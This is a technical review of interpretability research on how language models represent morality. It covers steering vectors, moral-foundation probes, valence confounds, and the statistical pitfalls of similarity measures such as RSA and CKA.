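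The geometry explains much of this. Any two vectors can be split into a part they share, $s$, and a part that separates them, $d$:

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d$$

For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, the part that separates them accounts for $(1-c)/2$ of each vector's squared length. Xu and Sun found that this share was 5 to 8 percent, which means a cosine similarity of about 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as a vector built from an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical theory, and vectors for three other theories also contained it.

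This shared part isn't necessarily a good–bad axis. Both instructions ask for an ethical theory and the neutral one doesn't, so the subtraction was bound to pick up that request. The method can separate some pairs, though. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built the same way, overlapped less, and each moved answers towards its own tone.

In Xu and Sun's replication, all three models fell below the same numerical threshold, fixed in advance, which is a stricter test than finding similar-looking patterns. But the result only compares two vectors within each model. Two models can each have a 7 percent separating part without being alike in any other way.

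### How a question is framed and how the model judges it

Whether Shi's study is relevant to this debate depends on how one interprets its two directions. One probe detects whether a question is framed by a rule or by consequences, and the other detects whether the action is acceptable. The dataset crosses these properties in a 2×2 design, with 180 training examples in each of the four groups. Shi correlated each text's scores along the two directions with its labels.

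| Model | Layer | Framing direction with framing | Framing direction with acceptability | Acceptability direction with acceptability | Scores along the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 of 28 | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 32 | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 32 | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

The remaining correlation, between the acceptability direction and framing, was below 0.06 in every model. Each direction thus correlates above 0.85 with its own property and barely correlates with the other. Shi concludes that the models don't represent both properties on a single axis of strictness.

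That seems right, but it is a modest conclusion. The design made framing and acceptability independent, so a probe for one gains nothing by picking up the other. Any two independent properties that a model can detect would probably pass the same test, such as the language of a question and the acceptability of the act it describes. The acceptability direction is itself a good–bad axis, so a model with only one moral direction, plus some way of representing how a question is worded, could produce the whole table. Relatedly, Shi avoids the words "deontological" and "utilitarian" because the study varies how someone poses a question, which is different from a moral theory.

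Another of Shi's tests suggests that wording matters a lot. Shi trained the framing probe on all but one source of scenarios and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy was 90 to 100 percent for three sources but 51.7 percent for the deontology part of ETHICS, where both kinds of question begin with the same phrase.

The steering results complicate the separation in the table. Among acceptable actions in Qwen, adding the framing direction raised the log ratio of "acceptable" to "unacceptable" by 2.24 on average, while subtracting the acceptability direction lowered it by 1.11. The framing direction is almost uncorrelated with acceptability, yet it shifted the log ratio about twice as far as the direction trained to read acceptability. Removing either direction had almost no selective effect, which suggests that Qwen has other ways to reach the same judgement.

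Shi's results are a qualitative replication across three models from different developers, with similar correlations. These correlations measure how well each model's own direction fits labels that Shi supplied, not how similar the models' activations are. The layers are also only roughly comparable, at 34 to 47 percent of each model's depth.

### Two dimensions by design

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, steer models between utilitarianism and deontology within a two-dimensional subspace. They first look for layers where the same attention heads (components that move information between tokens) predict both utilitarian and deontological judgements, but different units process the heads' output. Blocking the route to one theory's units leaves activations that lean towards the other theory. They then extract a utilitarian direction $u$ and a deontological direction $d$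 from the two sets of activations, using a method from brain-signal analysis that finds directions along which one set varies much more than the other.

A user then chooses weights $\alpha_U$ and $\alpha_D$ that add up to 1, such as 0.7 and 0.3. At each chosen layer, the method makes the smallest change to the activation $h$ that brings the two scores into the requested balance:

$$\Delta h = \frac{\log(\alpha_D/\alpha_U) - a \cdot h}{\|a\|^2}\,a, \qquad a = d - u$$

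Suppose $u$ is (1, 0), $d$ is (0, 1) and the activation is (2, 1), so it leans utilitarian. With equal weights, the logarithm is 0 and the formula gives a change of (−0.5, 0.5). The new activation is (1.5, 1.5), which scores the same on both directions. The two scores add up to 3 before and after, because every change is along $d - u$ and doesn't affect what the two directions share.

Yuan and colleagues chose two theories, and their extraction method returns a pair of directions for almost any two sets of activations, so their result is not evidence that morality has two dimensions in these models.

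The control worked well on Llama-2-7B. At all 11 settings from 0 to 100 percent utilitarian, the average result was within 5 percentage points of the requested value. But the measure only compares the probabilities that the model will continue "From a" with the first piece of "utilitarianism" or of "deontology". The two shares must add up to 100 percent, so the measure can't show both kinds of reasoning growing stronger together, the pattern Xu and Sun found. In a separate check, people judged that the justification fitted the named theory in 81 percent of Llama's answers and 85 percent of Vicuna-7B's.

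The same step can also have opposite effects in different models. Blocking the deontological route should raise the utilitarian share, and it did in Llama and Yi-1.5-6B, to 84 and 89 percent. In Vicuna, it lowered the share from 81 percent without steering to 61 percent. Vicuna also needed an additional step for finer control that the other two did not. Yuan and colleagues replicated a procedure across the three models but fitted the directions and settings to each one, so the models' directions could still be arranged quite differently.

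### Why different tests give different counts

Most of these results could arise if the theories share a large component and each adds a smaller one. Steering with either theory's vector would then have similar effects, as Xu and Sun found, while the angles could still show separate directions. Subtracting one direction from the other would remove the shared component, which may be why Yuan and colleagues could move Llama between theories. Shi's framing direction would be a further property of the question and would neither confirm nor contradict the other results.

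This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is loose. The shared component is an endorsement signal in one study and a request to apply a theory in another, and nobody has shown that these are the same. The steering results also conflict somewhat. When Xu and Sun steered along the axis that separates the two theories, at the scale found in their vectors, they got only about a tenth of the separation that prompting achieved, whereas Yuan and colleagues report close control. The difference could come from the models, from whether one layer or many were edited, or from whether the scoring used an answer's reasons or the name of a theory. Xu and Sun point out that neither Yuan and colleagues nor Shi used a competing direction as a control. Running both scoring methods on the same steered answers would help explain the difference.

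The count also depends on which texts are used. In OLMo-3, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found one dominant moral direction in *Moral Stories* alone, but three distinguishable directions when it extracted one from each of three datasets. The variance threshold, which had picked out nothing specifically moral, gave 385 dimensions. None of these is the true number of moral dimensions in the model, so researchers who compare counts between models need to use the same texts for each, as they do when comparing directions.

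A direction that a probe can read may also have no effect on the model's judgement. *Decoded but Unused*, by Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version and found that a probe could read the moral framing of an event in both. This information had a causal effect on the judgement only in the instruction-tuned version, where its alignment with the direction that determines the judgement was 8.4 times as large as in the base model. Two models could therefore have the same number of readable moral directions but use different numbers of them.

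## Checking that the direction is moral and not merely emotional or topical

Theft is unpleasant as well as wrong, and descriptions of theft often mention money, police and victims. A direction that separates thefts from gifts could therefore track unpleasantness, or crime as a topic, and still classify almost every text correctly. Two models that represent unpleasantness similarly could then have closely matching "moral" directions even if they represented morality differently.

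Unpleasantness is the most serious alternative, because language models clearly represent it. Psychologists describe emotions by their valence, or pleasantness, and their arousal, which runs from calm to agitated. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, mapped words for 26 emotions using internal features of Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B. In both models, and in both English and Chinese, a word's position on the map correlated with its valence and arousal scores, although the mapping method used the emotion labels, which makes such a pattern easier to find. Even small models' output reflects valence. In *Negative Before Positive* (2026), Llama-1B leaned towards positive words after 79 percent of good-news prompts, and Qwen-3B leaned towards negative words after 95 percent of negative prompts.

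Orion Reblitz-Richardson tested several alternative explanations in a series of three 2026 papers. The most relevant is *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, which covers three base models from the Allen Institute for AI: OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only 8 of the 64 sub-networks, or experts, in each layer. At every layer, Reblitz-Richardson trained one linear probe for each of the six moral foundations on 32 pairs of sentences and tested it on 8 more pairs. In OLMo-2 1B and OLMoE, each foundation's probe classified all 16 test sentences correctly at one or more layers. With so few sentences, the true accuracy could be as low as 79 percent.

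These probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones rather than right from wrong, so the moral sentence can describe a good deed. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) includes a pair from the same dataset in which the moral sentence has someone offering shelter to a person stranded in a storm, and the neutral one has someone offering directions to a person lost in a new city. Unpleasantness alone can't explain success on pairs like this. But both good and bad deeds may carry more emotion than neutral ones, so emotional intensity could still explain it.

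### Matched neutral twins

The simplest control is to pair each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, grammar and topic. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, pairs "She betrayed the woman" with "She greeted the woman". A probe can't separate these by length or sentence structure, but it can still use the word "betrayed". A classifier that used only how often each word appeared reached 86 percent accuracy on this dataset, so a probe's high score may reflect little more than vocabulary.

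Separate twins for each foundation also prevent a less obvious error. Suppose a researcher compares several concepts with one shared pool of neutral texts. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the average activations for two concepts and $p$ is the average for the pool, the differences in means are

$$v_i = a_i - p, \qquad v_j = a_j - p$$

The vectors $v_i = a_i - p$ and $v_j = a_j - p$ both contain $-p$. If $a_i$, $a_j$ and $p$ all have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, then $v_i \cdot v_j = p \cdot p = 1$, while $v_i$ and $v_j$ each have a squared length of 2. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, even though the two concepts have nothing in common. If each concept has its own neutral texts, and those texts are also unrelated, the cosine is 0.

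Reblitz-Richardson found close to this with six non-moral concepts. Their directions had a mean cosine of 0.53 when all six shared a pool of 40 neutral statements, and 0.013 when each had its own twins. The close match with 0.5 is partly luck, since the directions were probe weights rather than differences in means, and real activations are less regular than the 0.5 figure assumes. Still, the experiment shows that a shared neutral pool can make unrelated concepts look related.

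### Non-moral concepts built the same way

Six non-moral concepts provide a baseline for the moral directions: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The moral directions had a mean cosine of 0.26 at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees.

| Directions | Neutral texts | Mean cosine | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six moral foundations | Own twins | 0.26 | That the model has only one moral direction, which would give a value near 1 |
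| Six non-moral concepts | Own twins | 0.013 | That this method makes any six directions look related |
| Six non-moral concepts | One shared pool | 0.53 | That the moral figure is as high as a shared pool alone would produce |

The gap between the moral and non-moral directions is too large to be due to chance. When Reblitz-Richardson repeatedly resampled the training pairs, the average difference was 0.223, with a confidence interval of 0.202 to 0.244. The non-moral probes were also perfectly accurate at their best layers, so a failure to learn doesn't explain their low cosines.

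The moral directions share something that tense, formality and the others do not, but it is less clear that this shared component is moral. Tense has no obvious connection to topic or grammar, whereas all six foundations concern how people treat one another, often in emotional situations. A fairer baseline would use six related kinds of non-moral emotional text, such as descriptions of frightening weather, spoiled food and a warm bath, each paired with matching neutral texts. If those directions also had a mean cosine of about 0.26, emotion could explain the moral result. The paper describes a control of this kind, using positive and negative emotion, as its main missing control. It also doesn't report the cosine between its sentiment direction and its moral directions, which would be a quick partial check.

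Two other figures in the paper are less informative than they seem. The six directions span five "effective dimensions" at every layer, but the calculation first subtracts their average, which leaves at most five, and six random directions also give five. The first principal component's share of the variance among the directions, about 38 percent, only restates their mean cosine, as the paper acknowledges. For $k$ directions at roughly equal angles with mean cosine $\bar c$, this share is always about $[1 + (k-1)\bar c]/k$, which is 0.38 for six directions with a mean cosine of 0.26.

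### Violations of convention

Wrongdoing also departs from what people normally do, so a probe might detect oddness instead of wrongness. Violations of convention help test this because they are odd without being wrong. The Moral Foundations Vignettes, a standard set of short scenarios, include some. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples: in a care violation, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway, and in a violation of convention, someone keeps using an old rotary phone and refuses to buy a new one.

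A direction that scores the boy far higher than the phone user is probably not tracking oddness alone. It could still be tracking valence, because the subway scene is much more unpleasant. The directions of Yu and colleagues, whose comparison texts include breaches of convention, could also be tracking valence.

### Texts matched for valence

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) come closest to separating morality from valence. They tested whether models confuse moral value with two other kinds of value, grammatical correctness and price. For the grammar test, they described 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of errors. People rated morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05.

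The models often did not separate morality from grammar. Cho and colleagues extracted a moral direction by difference in means from 48 good and 48 bad deeds, and a grammatical direction from correct and incorrect sentences. In Qwen2.5 7B, the test sentences' scores along the two directions correlated at up to 0.75. Immoral content lowered a sentence's grammar score, but grammatical errors had no clear effect on its moral score. The moral direction was also unrelated to people's ratings of animal size, temperature and wetness, so it did not track every property.

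They then checked whether valence could explain the confusion. They wrote scenarios with no moral content, ranging from pleasant (the first warm day after winter) to unpleasant (a dead rat behind a cupboard), and asked the models to rate them. In the 11 models that had confused morality with grammar, grammar ratings had an average correlation of 0.18 with valence and 0.37 with morality. Only Gemma-3 4B's correlation with valence was statistically significant. The results for price were less clear. Valence affected price ratings in 8 of 19 models, and in Qwen2.5 7B these ratings correlated more strongly with valence (0.85) than with morality (0.73).

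Another test varied both morality and valence but weakened the correlation between them. In one pair of texts, a stallholder who has sold almost nothing all morning runs after an old man to return an overpayment, while one who has sold out by noon keeps the extra money. Claude Opus 4.8 rated both texts 5.0 for valence, but rated the first 7.0 for morality and the second 2.8. Across the grammar set, this design lowered the correlation between morality and valence from 1.00 to 0.57. After adjusting for the remaining valence, Cho and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.30 between Qwen2.5 7B's morality and grammar ratings. In the price set, the adjusted correlation between morality and price ratings was 0.46.

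These results suggest that moral content affects the models' answers in ways that valence does not fully explain. They don't show that the moral direction is distinct from a valence direction, because both valence tests used the models' ratings rather than their activations. The two stallholder texts would work well for a test that uses activations, since their scores along the direction should differ if it tracks morality and be about the same if it tracks valence.

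Intervening on the moral direction also leaves open whether it is specifically moral. Removing it had no reliable effect, so Cho and colleagues reversed each activation's component along it. In Qwen2.5 7B, this lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. It also raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55, and left ratings of animal size and the other non-value properties unchanged. The direction therefore affects several kinds of evaluation. It could be a moral direction that interferes with other judgements or a general good–bad direction. Reblitz-Richardson also steered OLMo-2 7B along its foundation directions and found the largest effects on text about the matching foundation, but did not compare these effects with those of random directions.

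### New wording and new templates

Researchers can also test a probe on texts with different wording, which matters because the ethical-theory probes of Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan turned out to depend partly on templates. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs in which both sentences have the same main verb and only the context makes the act right or wrong:

| What changes | Labelled moral | Labelled immoral |
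|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to protect her brother | She lied to her parents to humiliate him |
| Target | He gave his last loaf to a hungry stranger | He gave it to a wealthy stranger |
| Consequence | He kept a secret to keep his sister safe | He kept it to keep her hurt |
| Role | A judge accepted a gift to free an innocent prisoner | A judge accepted one to free a guilty prisoner |

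Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of these types and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the changed words with the other three. In OLMo-2 1B, the probe's average accuracy was 84.8 percent, compared with 59.8 percent for a word-counting classifier, so the probe was not relying only on particular words.

The test is also evidence against the simplest valence explanation, that the probe tracks only how pleasant the changed word is. "Protect" is more pleasant than "humiliate", but "hungry" is less pleasant than "wealthy", so such a probe should do badly when the target pairs are held out. Accuracy was at least 80 percent on every type. The valence of the whole scene could still matter, since feeding a hungry person is heartwarming. Some labels are also debatable. Giving bread to a rich man is hardly immoral, and a judge who takes a gift to free a prisoner has arguably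 done wrong whether or not the prisoner is innocent.

Style affects the probes in a more limited way. Reblitz-Richardson applied the foundation probes, trained on short statements, to 300 moral dilemmas written as brief stories. Accuracy fell to 61.3 percent in OLMo-2 1B and 54.0 percent in OLMo-2 7B, but the directions still scored the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 90 percent of pairs. The change of style had shifted the scores of both texts up or down together, so the old boundary no longer reliably separated moral from neutral.

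Style also complicates the paper's claim about how models represent dilemmas. Reblitz-Richardson trained a new probe for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations in conflict, such as care against authority. On average, at most 11.8 percent of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4.4 percent for unrelated foundations. The paper concludes that most of the remainder represents the conflict itself. Some of the remainder must be style, because the dilemma directions formed a separate cluster from the foundation directions until Reblitz-Richardson removed everything outside the moral subspace. Some is probably noise, because each dilemma had only 16 training pairs.

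A harder test is to extract the directions again from texts by other authors, as Reblitz-Richardson did in OLMo-2 7B with 30 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. The cosine between the old and new directions for the same foundation ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the agreement is probably real, but it is weak. The paper gives no figures for mismatched foundations, such as care from one dataset and fairness from the other, so the agreement might come from what all the moral directions share. The positive cosines among the six vignette directions, which the paper also counts as a replication, may come from their shared neutral baseline, since the same construction gave a cosine of 0.53 for unrelated concepts.

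### Resampling for stability

Each foundation probe in OLMo-2 1B has 2,049 parameters but was trained on only 64 sentences. To see how much a probe's direction depends on the sample, Reblitz-Richardson retrained it 200 times, each time on 32 sentence pairs drawn at random with replacement. A direction counted as stable if the retrained directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original. In the 1B model, nearly all directions from layer 6 onwards were stable, while most earlier ones fell slightly short. In the 7B model, 110 of 192 combinations of foundation and layer were stable.

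A cosine of 0.8 still corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. The test also somewhat overstates agreement, because each new sample contains about 20 of the original 32 pairs. This much noise matters when measuring the angle between two directions. If two estimated directions each have a cosine of 0.8 with the true ones, and their errors are unrelated, a true cosine of 0.40 between them would appear as about 0.26.

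The measured similarity also depends on the estimator. At layer 0, the mean cosine among the moral directions was 0.22 with probe weights and 0.41 with differences in means.

### Changes during training

The Allen Institute published 37 checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-2 1B from the first 36,000 steps of training. Reblitz-Richardson extracted the foundation directions from each.

| Training step | Mean cosine among moral directions | Mean probe accuracy |
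|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The directions quickly acquire a shared component and then slowly move apart again, while accuracy hardly changes. An earlier run of this analysis, with no fixed random seed for the probes, showed spikes at every 5,000th step. Fixing the seed removed them, which is another sign that the angles are sensitive to details of the method.

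Reblitz-Richardson used the same checkpoints to test when different properties become readable. Average accuracy reached 70 percent at step 1,000 for moral words, 2,000 for sentiment, 5,000 for the context-dependent moral pairs and 6,000 for grammar. This order probably reflects the difficulty of the texts, since a word-counting classifier's accuracy on the four datasets falls in the same order (86, 80, 63 and 59 percent). The earlier result for moral words therefore doesn't show that morality is independent of sentiment.

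### Whether the three models share an arrangement

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* concludes that the geometry is consistent across architecture and size. Its evidence is mostly average cosines. Across layers, the mean ranged from 0.216 to 0.274 in OLMo-2 1B, from 0.219 to 0.287 in OLMoE and from 0.193 to 0.244 in OLMo-2 7B. These ranges are similar, but two models can have the same average and quite different arrangements, as in this invented example:

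| Pair of foundations | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Care and fairness | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Care and authority | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Fairness and authority | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Care is closest to fairness in model A and to authority in model B, a difference that only the individual cosines show. The paper lists all 15 cosines for three layers of OLMo-2 1B and shows side-by-side heat maps of one layer each from the 1B and 7B models, but it never correlates one model's cosines with another's.

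The closest the paper comes to this check is a clustering result. In both OLMo-2 1B and OLMoE, care and sanctity are the foundations that most consistently cluster together, which the paper attributes to a shared concern with protection. However, their cosine similarity is below average at all three layers reported for OLMo-2 1B (0.201, 0.229 and 0.195), so they may cluster together mainly because neither is close to the other foundations.

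The paper also found no sign of the division that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, with care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. But the test could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05, because six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only 10 ways, which makes 0.10 the lowest possible p-value. The observed p-values were 0.30 or higher in all three models. In OLMo-2 1B, liberty and authority are one of the closest pairs despite belonging to different groups. Both concern people with power over others, so their similarity could come from a shared topic.

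Like average cosines, similar accuracy is a poor guide to similarity. With a single probe for all moral content, OLMo-2 1B and OLMoE both peaked at 99.0 percent accuracy. But when Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations, OLMoE's probes failed at a noise level 4.2 times lower. *Output Dilution* traces this to the experts' combined output, which is 74 times smaller than the output of the corresponding part of OLMo-2. Moral content was readable from almost every expert, so the weakness did not come from a few specialised ones. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the size of each layer's activations, the gap for the foundation probes shrank from about 2.3 times to 1.2, which means that most of the apparent difference came from the size of the activations.

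Adding noise can still show differences between models that accuracy does not. Reblitz-Richardson further trained three copies of an early OLMo-2 1B checkpoint, one on fables, one on blunt statements such as "Stealing is wrong" and one on non-moral prose. Moral probes on the three copies had almost the same peak accuracy, 74 to 75 percent, but the copy trained on blunt statements tolerated the least noise. It still tolerated the least after scaling, but only by a narrow margin.

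Correlating the printed cosines for OLMo-2 1B illustrates how arrangements could be compared directly. Layers 7 and 15 have the same mean cosine, 0.262, but the values range from 0.188 to 0.329 at layer 7 and from 0.138 to 0.415 at layer 15. The correlation between the two layers' 15 values is 0.96, so the pattern is nearly the same but more pronounced at layer 15. Between layers 0 and 7 the correlation is 0.74. The same calculation between models would need only 15 numbers from each, but with so few numbers and such noisy directions, even a high correlation would be uncertain. All three models also come from one laboratory and were trained on similar text, so a match between them could reflect that shared text.

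## Measuring similarity between two models

Correlating the cosines from two layers of OLMo-2 1B showed whether the same foundations were close together in both. The same method works for two models, because it compares only the similarities within each one. (Methods that use shared anchors or a linear map between the models are more useful for transferring a direction.)

There are several ways to measure how similar two models are, and the choice affects the result. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that widely used measures often disagree even about whether networks that differ only in their random starting point learn similar representations.

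### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers often need to compare recordings that have no units in common. *Monkey EEG links neuronal color and motion information across species and scales*, for example, uses RSA to compare brain areas, measurement methods and species.

For each model, RSA starts with a table of the dissimilarities between all pairs of items, such as $D_{ij} = 1 - \cos(x_i, x_j)$. The score is the rank correlation between the two tables, counting each pair once:

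$$\text{RSA} = \rho_S\big(D^A_{ij},\, D^B_{ij}\big), \qquad i<j$$

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho_S$, replaces each number with its rank. The score is 1 if both models put the pairs in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Ranking cosines instead of dissimilarities gives the same score, because it reverses the order for both models.

RSA does not depend on how large the similarities are, so a model whose cosines run from 0.1 to 0.2 can match one whose cosines run from 0.1 to 0.9. But a high score requires the two models to order all the pairs similarly, including pairs of concepts that are far apart. The two invented models in the previous section, which both had a mean cosine of 0.27, have an RSA score of −1.

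Here is an example with four foundations, where rank 1 is the closest pair:

| Pair | Model A | Rank | Model B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care and fairness | 0.50 | 2 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Care and loyalty | 0.30 | 4 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Care and authority | 0.10 | 6 | 0.15 | 6 |
| Fairness and loyalty | 0.40 | 3 | 0.30 | 4 |
| Fairness and authority | 0.20 | 5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Loyalty and authority | 0.60 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |

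Only two ranks differ, each by 1, so the squared differences add up to 2. With six pairs and no ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6\,(6^2 - 1)} = 0.94$$

This looks like near-perfect agreement, and a standard significance test would support this. Six unrelated numbers can come in 720 orders, and only six of those orders would score 0.94 or higher, which gives a p-value of 0.008.

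But the six cosines depend on each other, because each foundation appears in three of them. A fair test shuffles the foundation names in model B's table, moving each row together with its column. The monkey study shuffles its stimulus labels this way 10,000 times. Four foundations have only 24 possible labelings, so we can check them all.

Two of the 24 labelings score 0.94 or higher. One is the correct labeling, and the other swaps care and fairness in model B. The p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083, about ten times the p-value from the standard test. We can't tell from these numbers whether model B's "care" corresponds to model A's "care" or to its "fairness".

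Four foundations have only 24 labelings, so even a perfect correlation can't have a p-value below 1/24, or 0.042. Five foundations have 10 pairs and 120 labelings, and six have 15 pairs and 720 labelings, so studies with five or six can reach significance. But a high correlation may reflect very little shared structure. Suppose two models of six foundations agree only on the split between individualizing and binding foundations, with every cosine 0.4 within a group and 0.2 between groups. The correlation is 1, but 72 of the 720 labelings preserve the groups, so the p-value is 0.10, the same limit as in Reblitz-Richardson's test for this split.

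Noise is also a problem, because each of the six foundations appears in five of the 15 pairs, so one badly estimated direction can distort a third of the table. With so few concepts, a study could detect that two models arrange them very differently, but it would be hard to show that they match in detail. Comparing individual texts provides much more data, since 240 texts form 28,680 pairs, though texts about the same foundation aren't independent of one another either.

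### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks. Let each row of a matrix $X$ be model A's activation for one text, after subtracting the average activation, and let $Y$ be the same for model B. The products $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ are tables of inner products between texts. An inner product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as the angle between them. CKA is then

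$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

This measure is the cosine similarity between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a model's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it.

CKA is stricter than RSA, because the relative sizes of the inner products have to match as well as their order. But it gives most of the weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Suppose both models represent text length in the same way, with a variance of 10, and each also represents ten other properties, with a variance of 1 each, none of which match. Half of each model's variance is then unrelated to the other's, but CKA is still 100/110, or 0.91, because it squares the variances. If morality were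 one of those ten properties, the mismatch would barely lower the score.

Canonical correlation analysis is the best-known measure that ignores any reversible linear change to a model's space, including stretching some directions and shrinking others. Kornblith and colleagues show that no measure of this kind is meaningful when there are more dimensions than texts. With 240 texts in 4,096 dimensions, for example, some reversible linear map will almost always carry one model's activations exactly onto the other's, whatever the models have learned. Most moral datasets have this problem because they contain hundreds of texts, while the models have thousands of dimensions.

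RSA and CKA are also not fully independent. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that under certain conditions linear CKA is equivalent to a version of RSA that adjusts for correlations between the entries of the tables. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated tests.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

Another approach looks only at which items are closest to each item. If $N_A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in model A, and $N_B(i)$ is the same in model B, the score for $n$ items is

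$$\text{mutual } k\text{NN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

For example, if four of the ten nearest neighbours of a text about lying to a friend are the same in both models, that text contributes 0.4 to the average. Huh and colleagues used this measure in their work on the Platonic representation hypothesis, with ten neighbours and 1,024 items.

The measure doesn't account for how far away the neighbours are or how the model arranges everything else. But when two texts are almost equally close, a tiny difference can determine which one ranks tenth, and the score drops if that text differs between the models.

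| Measure | What must match for a score of 1 | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | The order of all pairs, from closest to farthest | The sizes of the similarities |
| CKA | All inner products, up to one overall scale | The axes, with low-variance directions counting for little |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | The $k$ closest items to every item | Distances, and the arrangement of everything farther away |

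### Why unrelated models do not score zero

Two unrelated models will have a CKA of about 0.94 if both represent each of 240 texts with 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1.

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The inner product of a text's vector with itself is about 4,096, while its inner product with another text's vector is typically about 64 in magnitude, the square root of 4,096. Both models' tables therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else. The diagonal shows only that each text resembles itself, which is true in every model.

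After squaring, there are 240 diagonal entries of about 4,096² and 240 × 239 other entries that average 4,096. The diagonal's share of the total is

$$\frac{4{,}096}{4{,}096 + 239} \approx 0.94$$

The diagonals of the two tables match almost exactly. The other entries have unrelated signs, so their products mostly cancel, leaving mainly the diagonal's contribution.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić derive the effect of width more formally in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They consider the table $C$ of covariances between each coordinate of one model and each coordinate of the other. With $n$ texts, each entry of $C$ has an expected square of $1/(n-1)$ even if the models are unrelated. The entries are individually small, but there are $d_A d_B$ of them:

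$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C\|^2 = \frac{d_A d_B}{n-1}$$

This is the numerator of the CKA formula. If both models have width $d$ and normally distributed coordinates, the denominator is about $d(n+d)/(n-1)$. Dividing gives a chance score of about $d/(n+d)$, which is again 0.94. A researcher would need about 37,000 texts to bring it down to 0.10.

The inflation also hides real similarity. Suppose half of the variance in each model comes from a shared source. CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited texts but 0.96 with 240 texts, barely above the 0.94 that unrelated models would score with the same 240 texts.

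The other measures behave differently. If each model's ten neighbours were drawn at random from the 239 other texts, the expected overlap would be 10/239, or about 0.04, whatever the models' widths. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA stays close to zero on average because it leaves out the diagonal. Unbiased CKA, a corrected version of CKA, also sets the diagonal to zero.

Real activations don't vary equally in all their dimensions, so 0.94 is an extreme case. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along a model's principal components, the effective number of dimensions is

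$$r = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This number replaces $d$ in the chance score. A model with 4,096 coordinates but only 50 effective dimensions would have a chance CKA of about 50/290, or 0.17.

The width effect still appears in real networks. Gröger and colleagues compared image models of different widths on the same 1,024 images. The score that a pair needed to beat chance rose with the models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88. If a study finds that large models have higher uncorrected CKA than small ones, part of the difference may be due to width.

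### Choosing the best layer pair

Two 32-layer models have 1,024 possible pairs of layers, one from each model. Nobody knows in advance which layers should correspond, so many studies compute a score for every pair and report the highest. The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical chance score, and it grows with the number of pairs.

If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.040 and a standard deviation of 0.005, the highest of four would average about 0.045 and the highest of 1,024 about 0.056. Real layers resemble their neighbours, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. When Gröger and colleagues filled the layers of two imaginary models with random numbers, the best CKA score was higher with 128 layers per model than with two. Larger models tend to be deeper and wider, so both errors make them look more alike.

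Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing each model's layer without looking at the other model. They can use Shi's Fisher ratio or a fixed relative depth, such as the 65 percent that Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan used for their probes. The chosen layers may not be the best match, but the score will be easier to interpret.

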